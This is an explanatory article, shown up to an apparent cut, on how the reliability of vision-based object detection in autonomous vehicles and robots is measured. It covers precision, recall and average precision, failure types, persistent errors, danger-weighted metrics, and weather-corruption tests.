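# Assessing the reliability of vision-based object recognition in robots and autonomous vehicles

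## How a machine recognises objects and how recognition fails

Object recognition means finding and naming the things in an image or other sensor reading, such as a car, a pedestrian or a mug. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and warehouse arms depend on it because their software chooses movements based on a description of the surroundings. Engineers usually split such a machine into perception, which builds the description; planning, which selects a manoeuvre; and actuation, which carries it out by steering, braking or moving a joint. Spare hardware can protect actuation against breakdowns, and formal driving rules can keep the planner from choosing an unsafe manoeuvre, but the rules help only if the description is correct. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) therefore expected perception to become the main source of error in automated vehicles.

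Recognition software of this kind learns from examples. Developers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and labelled them, then adjust a neural network until its output comes close to the labels. Nobody writes down a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) note in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that without a full specification, nobody can fully verify the software, and testing remains incomplete.

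### From camera image to object list

A car's perception stack is the sensors and software that turn images and other signals into a description of the surroundings. It passes each camera image to an object detector, a model that marks each object it finds with a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector usually produces many more boxes than there are objects, so developers set a confidence threshold and the software discards every box below it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, describe the threshold as a configuration setting, so the same detector can report more or fewer objects depending on how it is configured. A low threshold keeps objects that are hard to detect, such as a half-hidden cyclist, but also keeps false detections, such as shadows, while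 a high threshold removes both.

A single image holds little information about movement. A tracker links an object's boxes in successive images (frames) into one history and calculates the object's speed and heading from its change in position between frames. It also keeps track of objects that the detector briefly misses. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stationary car ahead only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames.

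The software then combines the camera's results with those of other sensors. A camera captures colour and shape but gives distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar directly measures both distance and speed. The results sometimes conflict, as when the camera detector marks an object where the lidar detector finds nothing. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies these conflicts object by object, because a fusion program has to choose which sensor's result to use for each object.

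The planner usually receives an object list, such as a car 22 metres ahead moving at 8 metres per second and a pedestrian 15 metres ahead on the right, walking towards the kerb. It can instead receive an occupancy grid, which records which patches of ground are free without naming what fills the others. Some developers train a single network to go from camera images to a driving path, which leaves no object list to inspect. In the modular design, the planner works from the list alone, so it chooses a manoeuvre without accounting for a cyclist missing from the list.

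### Counting hits and misses

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the box drawn around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A detected box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 3,000 pixels with it, and together they cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Under the common rule that a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5, the detection counts as correct. If the detected box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33, and the tester records both a false detection for the unmatched box and a missed detection for the pedestrian.

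Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In an invented example, an image contains five pedestrians and the detector produces six "pedestrian" boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence and gives both measures after each box is added.

| Confidence | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
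|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | poster at a bus stop | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.55 | pedestrian 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | litter bin | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.20 | pedestrian 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1.00 but lowers recall to 0.40. The detector produced no box for the fifth pedestrian, so changing the threshold cannot correct that miss.

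Average precision (AP) summarises the table in one number. It adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall: AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ. Here recall rises by 0.2 at four of the six boxes, so AP is 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. COCO, a large public image collection, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Some driving datasets match detections to objects by the distance in metres between their centres instead of by IoU.

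An average over classes can hide how well a detector recognises the class that matters most. *WorkIng* (2026), a test set of highway work zones, reports similar daytime mean average precision (mAP) for the lidar detector CenterPoint (0.76) and for BEVFusion (0.75), which combines lidar with cameras. Both score 0.95 on cars, but CenterPoint does better on pedestrians (0.71 against 0.64) and BEVFusion on motorcycles (0.80 against 0.68). PETR, which uses only cameras, scores 0.60 on cars and 0.12 on pedestrians, a poor result for work zones, where people work on foot.

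AP also ignores how dangerous an error is. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the example of two vehicles, one on a collision course and one pulling away at speed. Missing either vehicle lowers the detector's AP by the same amount, a problem that danger-weighted scores are meant to correct. AP also requires confidence scores. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) tested models that describe images in words and supply no usable score for each box, so the study had to count errors by type instead.

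### The kinds of failure

The error count in that surgical study follows *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which sorts a detector's errors into six types: wrong class, wrong position, both at once, a duplicate box, a box on background, and a missed object. *TIDE* measures the importance of each type by correcting only the errors of that type and calculating how much AP rises. An older COCO tool corrected the types one after another without undoing the earlier corrections, and Bolya and colleagues showed that changing the order drastically changed the apparent importance of each type. A claim that a detector's "main problem" is background clutter may therefore result from the order in which the errors were corrected.

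These types describe single images. A moving machine can fail in time as well, which gives six kinds of failure that matter in operation.

A *missed detection* occurs when a detector fails to report an object that is present. A car's detector might miss a child stepping out between parked vans, or a drone's might miss a branch across its path. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes missed detections from blind regions, which are whole areas that the sensors do not cover, perhaps because of where the manufacturer mounted them. Better recognition software cannot detect objects in a blind region.

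False detections can make a car brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist, which drivers call phantom braking, or make a hospital delivery robot stop in an empty corridor because of a reflection in the polished floor. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that some false pedestrian boxes are more disruptive than others. An extra box beside a real crowd changes little because the car should be slowing anyway. The study uses the term "ghost detections" only for boxes unrelated to any pedestrian.

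*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives the example of software that misclassifies a pedestrian as a stationary object. Even if the software locates the pedestrian perfectly, a planner that treats them as stationary will leave too little room. A waste-sorting arm that misclassifies a battery as scrap plastic sends it to the shredder.

How precisely a system must locate an object depends on the task. Bolya and colleagues note that a doctor can correct a tumour's outline by hand, whereas a slight error in position spoils a robot's grip. On the road, small errors can add up over time. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a car waiting to turn left across traffic. Repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle produce a wrong estimate of that vehicle's speed, and the car turns into its path.

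Recognition can also fail because a detection arrives too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in half a second. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* attributes detection delays to overloaded processors, memory bottlenecks and slow transmission of sensor data, so a detector with excellent AP on a desktop computer may still be late in a vehicle. Similarly, a robot arm beside a conveyor belt closes its gripper behind the parcel if it uses an old position.

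A detection flickers when a detected object vanishes and returns, or when its class keeps changing. An Uber test vehicle kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle before it hit and killed her in Arizona in 2018. A warehouse robot stops and starts if its detection of the pallet truck ahead flickers. The tracker smooths over brief gaps, but the longer it waits before dropping a lost object, the longer it also keeps tracking objects that are not there.

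### Faults, limitations and conditions of use

Any of these failures can result from a fault, meaning that some part does not work as designed. For example, a connector works loose, a programming error discards every tenth frame, or, in an example from Oboril and colleagues, radiation flips a bit in memory. The same failures can also occur when every part works as designed. The network can receive a clean image and run without error, yet still give a person in a bulky costume a score below the threshold because its training did not prepare it for that case. Engineers call protection against faults "functional safety" and protection against the limitations of a system working as designed "safety of the intended functionality". A second computer running the same network guards against the flipped bit, but it will also miss the person in the costume.

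Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, exposes many limitations, even with everyday objects. *DASH* (2025), a study of image-describing models, used an object detector as a checking tool and found that it failed on plush mice and coloured eggs. The study also found reference labels that marked objects as absent from images that plainly contained them, so a measured error rate includes mistakes by the people who labelled the images.

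In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes an object, scene or signal to make the model err, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* uses "adversarial" more loosely, grouping vandalism with bad weather and ordinary obstruction as "adversarial driving scenarios". Keeping the term for deliberate acts is useful because one can look up how often it rains, whereas an attacker chooses when to act and which weakness to exploit.

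Developers limit a system's exposure to unfamiliar conditions by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A robotaxi's ODD might be limited to the mapped streets of one city, at speeds below 70 km/h and without snow.

Who has to catch an error depends on the level of automation. The standard scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and leaves out devices that only warn the driver. The main dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Level 2 driver assistance controls both speed and steering, but the human must remain fully engaged at all times. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels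 3 to 5, aims to perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD) without the driver's involvement. Missing one stopped lorry in a thousand might be tolerable for a detector backed up by an alert driver, but would be alarming if no driver were watching.

### Per image, per object, per hour

A reliability figure such as "one in a thousand" needs a unit. Reliability can mean the share of images without an error, the share of objects encountered that the system recognises in time, or the number of failures per hour of operation. These measures can give very different figures for the same machine.

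Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, a lidar detector from academic research, on 25,200 recorded frames, equal to 1.4 hours of driving. Three misses, lasting 17 frames in total, were severe enough that they could have led to a collision with serious injuries. Only 0.07 per cent of frames were affected, but that amounts to about two severe misses per hour, lasting 12 frames in total (the paper gives the rate as "12.1 errors/second", a slip for 12.1 per hour). The detector's recall was around 90 per cent, so it missed about one object in ten, mostly where the miss could do no serious harm.

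To estimate how often crashes would occur, they multiplied the hourly rate of bad frames by the share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision, about 0.2 according to drone recordings of German motorways. The result was one severe collision every 0.4 hours, whereas human drivers on those motorways average about 130,000 hours between severe accidents. The estimate can't be applied to commercial vehicles, because the test used one detector with one type of sensor and assumed that every vehicle ahead was standing still. It does show that a rate as low as 0.07 per cent is not enough by itself to establish that a detector is safe.

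Frame counts also don't measure how long each failure lasts. Oboril and colleagues compare two runs of 1,000 frames, one with a single miss lasting 500 frames and the other with 100 misses of five frames each. Both have a frame error rate of 0.5. A tracker that tolerates eight missed frames in a row would lose the object in the first run but keep track of it throughout the second.

The probability of a long gap in detection depends on whether misses are independent, as well as on the miss rate for single frames. If a detector misses a car in 10 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent of the last, the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Salay and colleagues explain when this calculation fails. They treat errors due to rain as independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by the car's reflective surface can recur because the surface is still there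 in later frames. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same one car in ten in every frame, so the probability of nine misses in a row is 10 per cent. This is a hundred million times higher than if the misses were independent, although the error rate per frame is the same.

Counting per object avoids this problem, since a car missed for nine frames counts as one failure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) counts per hazard encountered and distinguishes "timely and correct" detection from perception failure, so a late detection does not count as a success. However, converting a rate per object into a rate per hour requires knowing how many objects the machine meets each hour. A system that fails on one pedestrian in 10,000 will fail on average every 50 hours on a street with 200 pedestrians an hour, and every 5,000 hours on a road with two.

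### Warranted trust and felt trust

People rarely form their opinion of a machine from such figures. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot build trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have. People's behaviour can also differ from their stated attitude. Some say they trust a system but do not use it, and there is early evidence that others call AI untrustworthy but follow its advice anyway. With driver assistance, behaviour is what matters, because a driver who claims to doubt the system but reads a phone at 110 km/h is still relying on the detector.

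Warranted trust is reliance that the evidence about a system justifies, which may differ from the trust people feel. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for it: trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's actual capability, so that a change in the capability would change the trust. Suppose a driver trusts a car's detector because the dashboard shows a smooth display of surrounding traffic. If an engineer secretly made the detector worse at night but the display looked just as smooth, the driver would trust it as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted. By this definition, it would be unwarranted even if the detector were excellent, because the detector's capability is not what causes the trust.

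According to Jacovi and colleagues, test results can justify trust only if the test cases match the conditions in which the user will later depend on the system, and the score measures what the user is depending on. An mAP score from dry streets in daytime meets neither requirement for someone who wants to know whether the car will stop for a pedestrian on a wet night.

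## What recognition errors mean for the vehicle's decisions

Average precision (AP) gives every missed object of a class the same weight, however dangerous the miss, and averaging over classes to get mean average precision (mAP) does not correct this. If a dataset contains as many pedestrians as cars, missing a child in the vehicle's path lowers mAP about as much as missing a distant parked car. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how hard a vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error. On two public driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

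AP also doesn't measure when misses occur. If a child is visible in 20 images over two seconds, a detector that misses the first ten has the same recall as one that misses every other image, but the first detector leaves the car one second to brake instead of almost two.

Several research groups have proposed replacements for AP. They differ mainly in where the judgement of danger comes from.

### Weighting each object by its danger

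Ceccarelli and Montecchi derive the danger from geometry. Their model assumes that the vehicle and the object both keep their present speed and direction. It then calculates their distance now, the closest they will come to each other, and the time until that moment. The tester sets a limit for each quantity, and a quantity x with limit Z receives the score

κ = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²),

which is 1 when x is zero and falls to 0 at the limit. The scores for distance (d), closest approach (r) and time (t) combine into the object's criticality:

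κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

Reliability engineers use the same formula for a machine with three interchangeable parts that runs as long as at least one of them works. Here, a high score on any one quantity makes the object critical.

The table applies the formula to three invented objects around a car travelling at 10 metres per second. Both sets of limits come from Ceccarelli and Montecchi's experiments.

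| Object | Criticality with limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s | Criticality with limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Child 15 m ahead, whom the car will pass at 1 m | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Parked car 25 m ahead and 12 m to the side | 0.97 | 0 |
| Car 28 m behind and falling back | 0.13 | 0 |

The result depends largely on the limits. The wide limits give the parked car almost as much weight as the child, because the vehicle will draw level with the car in 2.5 seconds, while the narrow limits give the car no weight.

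Precision and recall then use these weights instead of counting each object as one. A detector that finds both cars but misses the child has an ordinary recall of 0.67. Its weighted recall is 0.52 with the wide limits and 0 with the narrow ones. A false detection just ahead of the vehicle likewise lowers weighted precision more than one far away.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, using 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to lie within 4 metres of the real car, the weighted ranking differed from the AP ranking for 1,425 combinations. When it had to lie within half a metre, the rankings differed for 567. The weights mostly reordered detectors that were already nearly equal. In one comparison, a detector scored higher than another on AP (0.889 against 0.886) but lower on the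 weighted score (0.926 against 0.929). Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise choosing the limits to suit the intended use, since a city street and a quiet motorway require different ones.

In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) avoid hand-picked limits by counting an object as relevant if it could rule out any path that the vehicle could otherwise physically and legally take. The calculation allows for the vehicle's reaction time and assumes that the other road user does the worst thing physically possible. This yields a list of objects that the detector must find on a motorway, but does not rank them or specify how accurately the detector must locate each one.

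### Comparing the planned paths

A planner can also serve as the judge. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a vehicle will drive, given a map and the surrounding objects. They run it twice on each scene, once with the real objects and once with the detector's. Each run gives a probability for every 30-centimetre square of ground at each quarter-second of the next four seconds. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

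PKL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability with the real objects, q is the probability with the detected ones, and the sum runs over all squares and time steps. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner can only drive on or stop, and that it gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it is given only the real objects. A false pedestrian far from the road might change the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, for a PKL of 0.002. A phantom car in the lane might reverse them to 0.1 and 0.9, for a PKL of 1.76. AP would treat the two false detections alike.

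The score behaved similarly on real detections. MEGVII, a leading lidar detector at the time, scored worst on a scene in which a false box made the truck ahead appear to be reversing towards the car. It scored best on a scene in which the car was waiting at a traffic light and several false pedestrians nearby made no difference. Philion and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of error-filled scenes on which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. When asked which errors were more dangerous, the workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 answers. Some workers' comments that the car had hit something suggest they misunderstood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

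Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, recalculated the PKL score for every entry in the nuScenes detection contest. PKL and mAP ranked the entries very similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among competitive detectors (mAP above 0.45). A developer choosing between good detectors would therefore often make a different choice depending on the metric.

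Guo and colleagues also found that MonoDIS, a camera-only detector, had an mAP of 0.30 over all scenes and only 0.08 at night, yet its median PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22. They suggest that streets are emptier at night, so planning is easier and errors matter less. PKL depends on the difficulty of the scene as well as the quality of the detector, so a tester who used it to compare day with night would wrongly conclude that MonoDIS works better in the dark.

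An error that changes the car's path a lot can also be less dangerous than one that changes it slightly. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes a car that makes a long but harmless detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, and another that swerves slightly and hits a cone because it has misjudged the cone's position. PKL is higher for the detour. The paper's own score, TIP, uses the costs the planner assigns to its options to measure how much the error weakens the planner's preference for the action that is actually best, compared with whichever alternative gains most.

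In one example, a car can either drive on or brake hard. Hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. The cone is actually to one side of the car's path, so driving on is better by 5. The detector wrongly places the cone in the path, which makes driving on appear worse by 5. The error shifts the comparison by 10 against driving on, so TIP is −10.

TIP's rankings can be counterintuitive. In a test with a car travelling at 14 metres per second, it ranked missing a stationary obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing one at 20. The car needed about 30 metres to stop, so timely detection would just have prevented a crash at 30 metres but not at 20. Braking would still have reduced the impact speed at 20 metres, so the ranking depends on how the planner's costs treat a slower impact. When ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed,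 they agreed with TIP over NDS in 82 per cent of comparisons and over PKL in 61 per cent.

Li and Yang also followed one detector through 15 rounds of training. Its NDS generally kept rising, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round, so the later benchmark gains did little for the planner. They stress that such results hold only for the planner used to produce them. A supplier selling the same detector to two carmakers with different planners would therefore need to score it separately with each.

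### Scoring the likely injury

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric, dating from a 2020 conference, that scores perception partly by the consequences of a crash. The metric starts from a quality score based on missed objects, false detections and how well the bounding boxes fit. It then predicts the movement of every real object for slightly longer than the vehicle needs to brake to a stop. If an undetected object comes within the safety distance during that time, the metric estimates the impact speed and multiplies the quality score by a penalty factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a probable death. A further factor lowers the score for late detections and reaches zero when the average delay, with long delays counted double, exceeds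 the braking time.

Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from KITTI, an older German driving dataset. They raised the speeds in the scene so that a collision would follow. The detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 100 per cent and its recall 56 per cent. It missed a cyclist in danger, and the safety score was 0. Over a larger set of KITTI recordings, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

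The same group's newer metric, EPSM, uses accident statistics to estimate injuries and also covers errors in detecting lanes. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each object a criticality C and a severity I, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them. For a vehicle on a collision course,

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5))),

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Further terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and any pedestrian within about five or six metres gets the full value of 1. The object score gives the worst error 16 times the weight of an ordinary one and the second-worst four times. A final step combines it with the lane score in a way that favours whichever of the two is worse.

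Severity comes from injury models fitted to real crashes. For pedestrians, the model uses the vehicle's speed and the person's age, and the risk rises with age. At 50 km/h, the published formulas give a severity of about 0.64 for a 40-year-old and 0.50 for an eight-year-old. Missing a child would therefore be rated less severe than missing an adult, which few safety engineers would want.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 crash scenarios, with 4,995 frames in all, from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated driving. In one, a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses the vehicle coming from the left that will hit it. Over 28 frames the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles. The averages show a similar gap:

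| Measure on DeepAccident | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.667 |
| F1 | 0.974 | 0.800 |
| Object safety score | 0.697 | 0.019 |
| Combined EPSM score, including lanes | 0.552 | 0.012 |

The "detectors" in this experiment were statistical models that produced misses and position errors at random, with settings the researchers controlled. The results show that a high F1 score can coexist with a fatal miss, but they cannot show how often a real detector produces such a miss. The verbal grades for these scores also need caution, because a score of 0.5 counts as "good" on the 2020 scale but "bad" on the EPSM scale.

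A better test of any such score is whether it predicts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores with the collision rates of simulated vehicles that drove using the detectors' output. One of them, NDS-USC, rewards boxes that fully cover the object as seen from the vehicle and do not place its near side too far away, since overestimating the gap to a truck is more dangerous than underestimating it. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC. On this evidence, mAP is a weak but still useful guide, accounting for about half of the variation in collision rates (0.70² ≈ 0.49).

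### From a confusion matrix to the probability of stopping

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) calculate the probability that a vehicle will do the right thing, which none of these scores measures. Their paper, *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the software gives each label to each kind of object. Each column adds up to 1. In their example, a car drives towards a stretch of pavement where there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing.

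| Label reported | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road consists of 65 cells, and the pavement lies beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is present, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there. Badithela and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which □ means "at every step". With x for the car's cell and v for its speed, the pedestrian rule is

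□ (no pedestrian, or x < 56, or (x = 56 and v = 0)).

The controller treats every label it receives as correct. If the label is "nothing", the vehicle speeds up to its maximum speed. If the label is "other object", the vehicle slows to one cell per step and keeps going. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller aims to stop the vehicle in cell 56. The speed can change by only one unit per step.

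Together, these define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Each state consists of the car's cell and speed. For each state, the method finds the move the controller would make after each of the three possible labels and gives that move the label's probability from the matrix. If two labels lead to the same move, their probabilities are added. Suppose a pedestrian is present and the car starts in cell 1 at the maximum speed of 10. The labels "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow to 9, so that move has a probability of 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. With the remaining probability of 3/15, the car stays at 10. A program called a model checker then adds the probabilities of the routes through the chain that obey the rule.

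For this starting point the sum is easy to do by hand. Slowing by one unit at every step takes the car 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56, so it cannot afford a single "nothing". In each of the first nine steps, either of the other labels will do. In the tenth, only "pedestrian" brings the car from speed 1 to a halt. The probability of stopping is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089,

or about 9 per cent. (The paper prints 0.895, a slip of the decimal point.) The matrix on its own would suggest a detector that is right about pedestrians two times in three. With a maximum speed of 1, the car does stop about two times in three, because only the last label matters.

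The method also shows how changing the detector would affect the car's behaviour. Raising recall for pedestrians while lowering precision makes the car more likely to stop when it should, but also more likely to stop unnecessarily for a litter bin. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either recall or precision cannot satisfy both rules.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Nothing on the pavement moves, and the software always locates the object correctly, erring only in the label. The same matrix applies at 50 cells as at one, although real detectors do worse at a distance. The controller has no tracker to smooth out an occasional wrong label. The chain also treats errors in successive images as independent.

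### Errors that persist

The last assumption can change the answer by many orders of magnitude, as the earlier comparison of independent misses with permanent ones showed. Errors can also persist for a while and then end. Take a detector that misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images. With independent images, ten misses in a row have a probability of about 10⁻¹³. Now suppose that after each miss, the next image is also a miss with probability 0.9, perhaps because the pedestrian is still standing in the same shadow. The probability becomes

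0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 per cent. The overall miss rate can still be 5 per cent, provided that a miss follows a successful detection only about once in 190 images.

| Probability that a miss repeats | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent images) | 0.00000000001% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5% |

A test report that gives only the miss rate per image is compatible with every row of this table. To choose between the rows, testers have to record how long the misses last. (Errors can also be shared between sensors, which undermines the protection that a second sensor offers.)

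Some published reliability arguments assume that errors are independent without testing it. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues suggest accepting a pedestrian if the detector finds them in at least two of three images. They treat the detector's AP of 90.2 per cent as its success rate and calculate that voting over independent images raises it to 97.3 per cent. If each miss repeats with probability 0.9, the same calculation gives 90.3 per cent, a gain of only 0.1 percentage points over a single image.

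Persistence can sometimes improve the outcome. In the car-and-pedestrian example, the car fails if a single "nothing" appears among ten labels. If the first label stayed the same throughout the approach, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", raising the probability of stopping from 9 per cent to 67. Assuming that errors are independent therefore underestimates the reliability of a controller that needs every image to be right, but greatly overestimates the reliability of one whose tracker already copes with short gaps. Overestimation is the greater concern because most vehicles have trackers.

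Long errors do occur in the output of real detectors. Using nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom object that lasted 19 seconds, 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car. They calculate the braking that such an object would demand in each image as

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. For a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead of a car at 8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this gives 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. Over the 19 seconds, however, the demand added up to a loss of 26 km/h.

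Kaul and colleagues measure the severity of a missed object by the hardest braking needed at any moment. In another dataset, Argoverse 2, the detector BEVFusion missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking needed peaked at 2.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. That figure probably understates the danger, because the recording vehicle was not relying on BEVFusion and slowed to a stop normally. A vehicle relying on BEVFusion would have kept its speed, and the braking needed would have kept rising. Kaul and colleagues say their measures can help find serious errors in recordings but cannot replace tests in which the vehicle responds to its software's output.

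### Driving models without an object list

Nearly all of these methods compare a list of detected objects with a list of real ones. End-to-end driving models, which use a single network to turn camera images into a path or steering commands, may not produce a list of detected objects. Si and colleagues note that developers favour these models because hand-designed interfaces between modules can discard useful information, but that measurable safety criteria are much harder to define for them. They limit their definition of reliability to systems with separate modules, and Mori and colleagues also assume an object list. If an end-to-end model drives too close to a cyclist, a tester cannot easily tell whether it failed to recognise the cyclist or recognised them and chose a bad path, and therefore whether to improve its recognition or its planning.

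The easiest way to test a driving model is to compare its planned path with a recorded drive. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) measures the average distance between the planned path and the one the vehicle took, over periods of up to 6.4 seconds. It also counts how often the planned path would hit a recorded road user. These are "open-loop" tests, because the model's choices have no effect on what happens next. A model that passes a parked van on a slightly different line from the human driver scores worse, even if its line is equally safe. Small scoring details also affect the results. *DriveMamba* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks represented obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares. They treated an obstacle smaller than a square as filling it, so they recorded collisions with empty space.

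In a "closed-loop" test, the model drives a simulated vehicle and each decision changes the images that follow, so the test shows the full effect of an error that persists. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* runs each model once through 913 scenes in the simulator AlpaSim and reports the share with an at-fault collision. One collision changes the result by 0.11 percentage points, so the test can separate poor models from better ones but cannot measure the rare failures that matter on public roads. It also counts only collisions at the front or side of the vehicle as at-fault, which excludes cases where a model brakes for an object that isn't there and the vehicle is hit from behind.

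Another approach is to have the model produce an object list. Liao and colleagues describe recent end-to-end models, such as UniAD and SparseDrive, that learn recognition and planning together but still output detections, tracks and a map, which testers can score with any of the measures above. When Liao and colleagues changed how SparseDrive learns to place its boxes, giving more weight to the side of each object nearest the vehicle, its collision rate fell by nearly 30 per cent. Better recognition evidently improved that model's driving. The list is still weaker evidence than in a modular system, where the planner has nothing else to work from. The planning part of a jointly trained network can use internal signals that never appear in the list, so a cyclist can be on the list and still have no influence on the path.

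## Tests in bad weather, darkness and unfamiliar surroundings

Every accuracy score applies only to conditions like those in the test images. The standard way to measure the effect of distribution shift is to change a trained detector's input in a controlled way, without retraining the detector, and record how far its accuracy falls. Testers can alter existing images by computer, which lets them change one thing at a time. They can also use photographs of real bad weather, but the streets, traffic and light in these usually differ as well.

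### Adding fog, snow and noise to test images

Most of these experiments follow the method of COCO-C, which Michaelis and colleagues published in 2019. A program applies 15 corruptions to the 5,000 validation images of COCO. Three add noise, four add blur, three imitate snow, frost and fog, and the other five change the brightness, contrast, shape, resolution or compression of the image. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image yields 75 altered copies. The objects stay in almost the same place, so testers can reuse the original bounding boxes as the correct answers.

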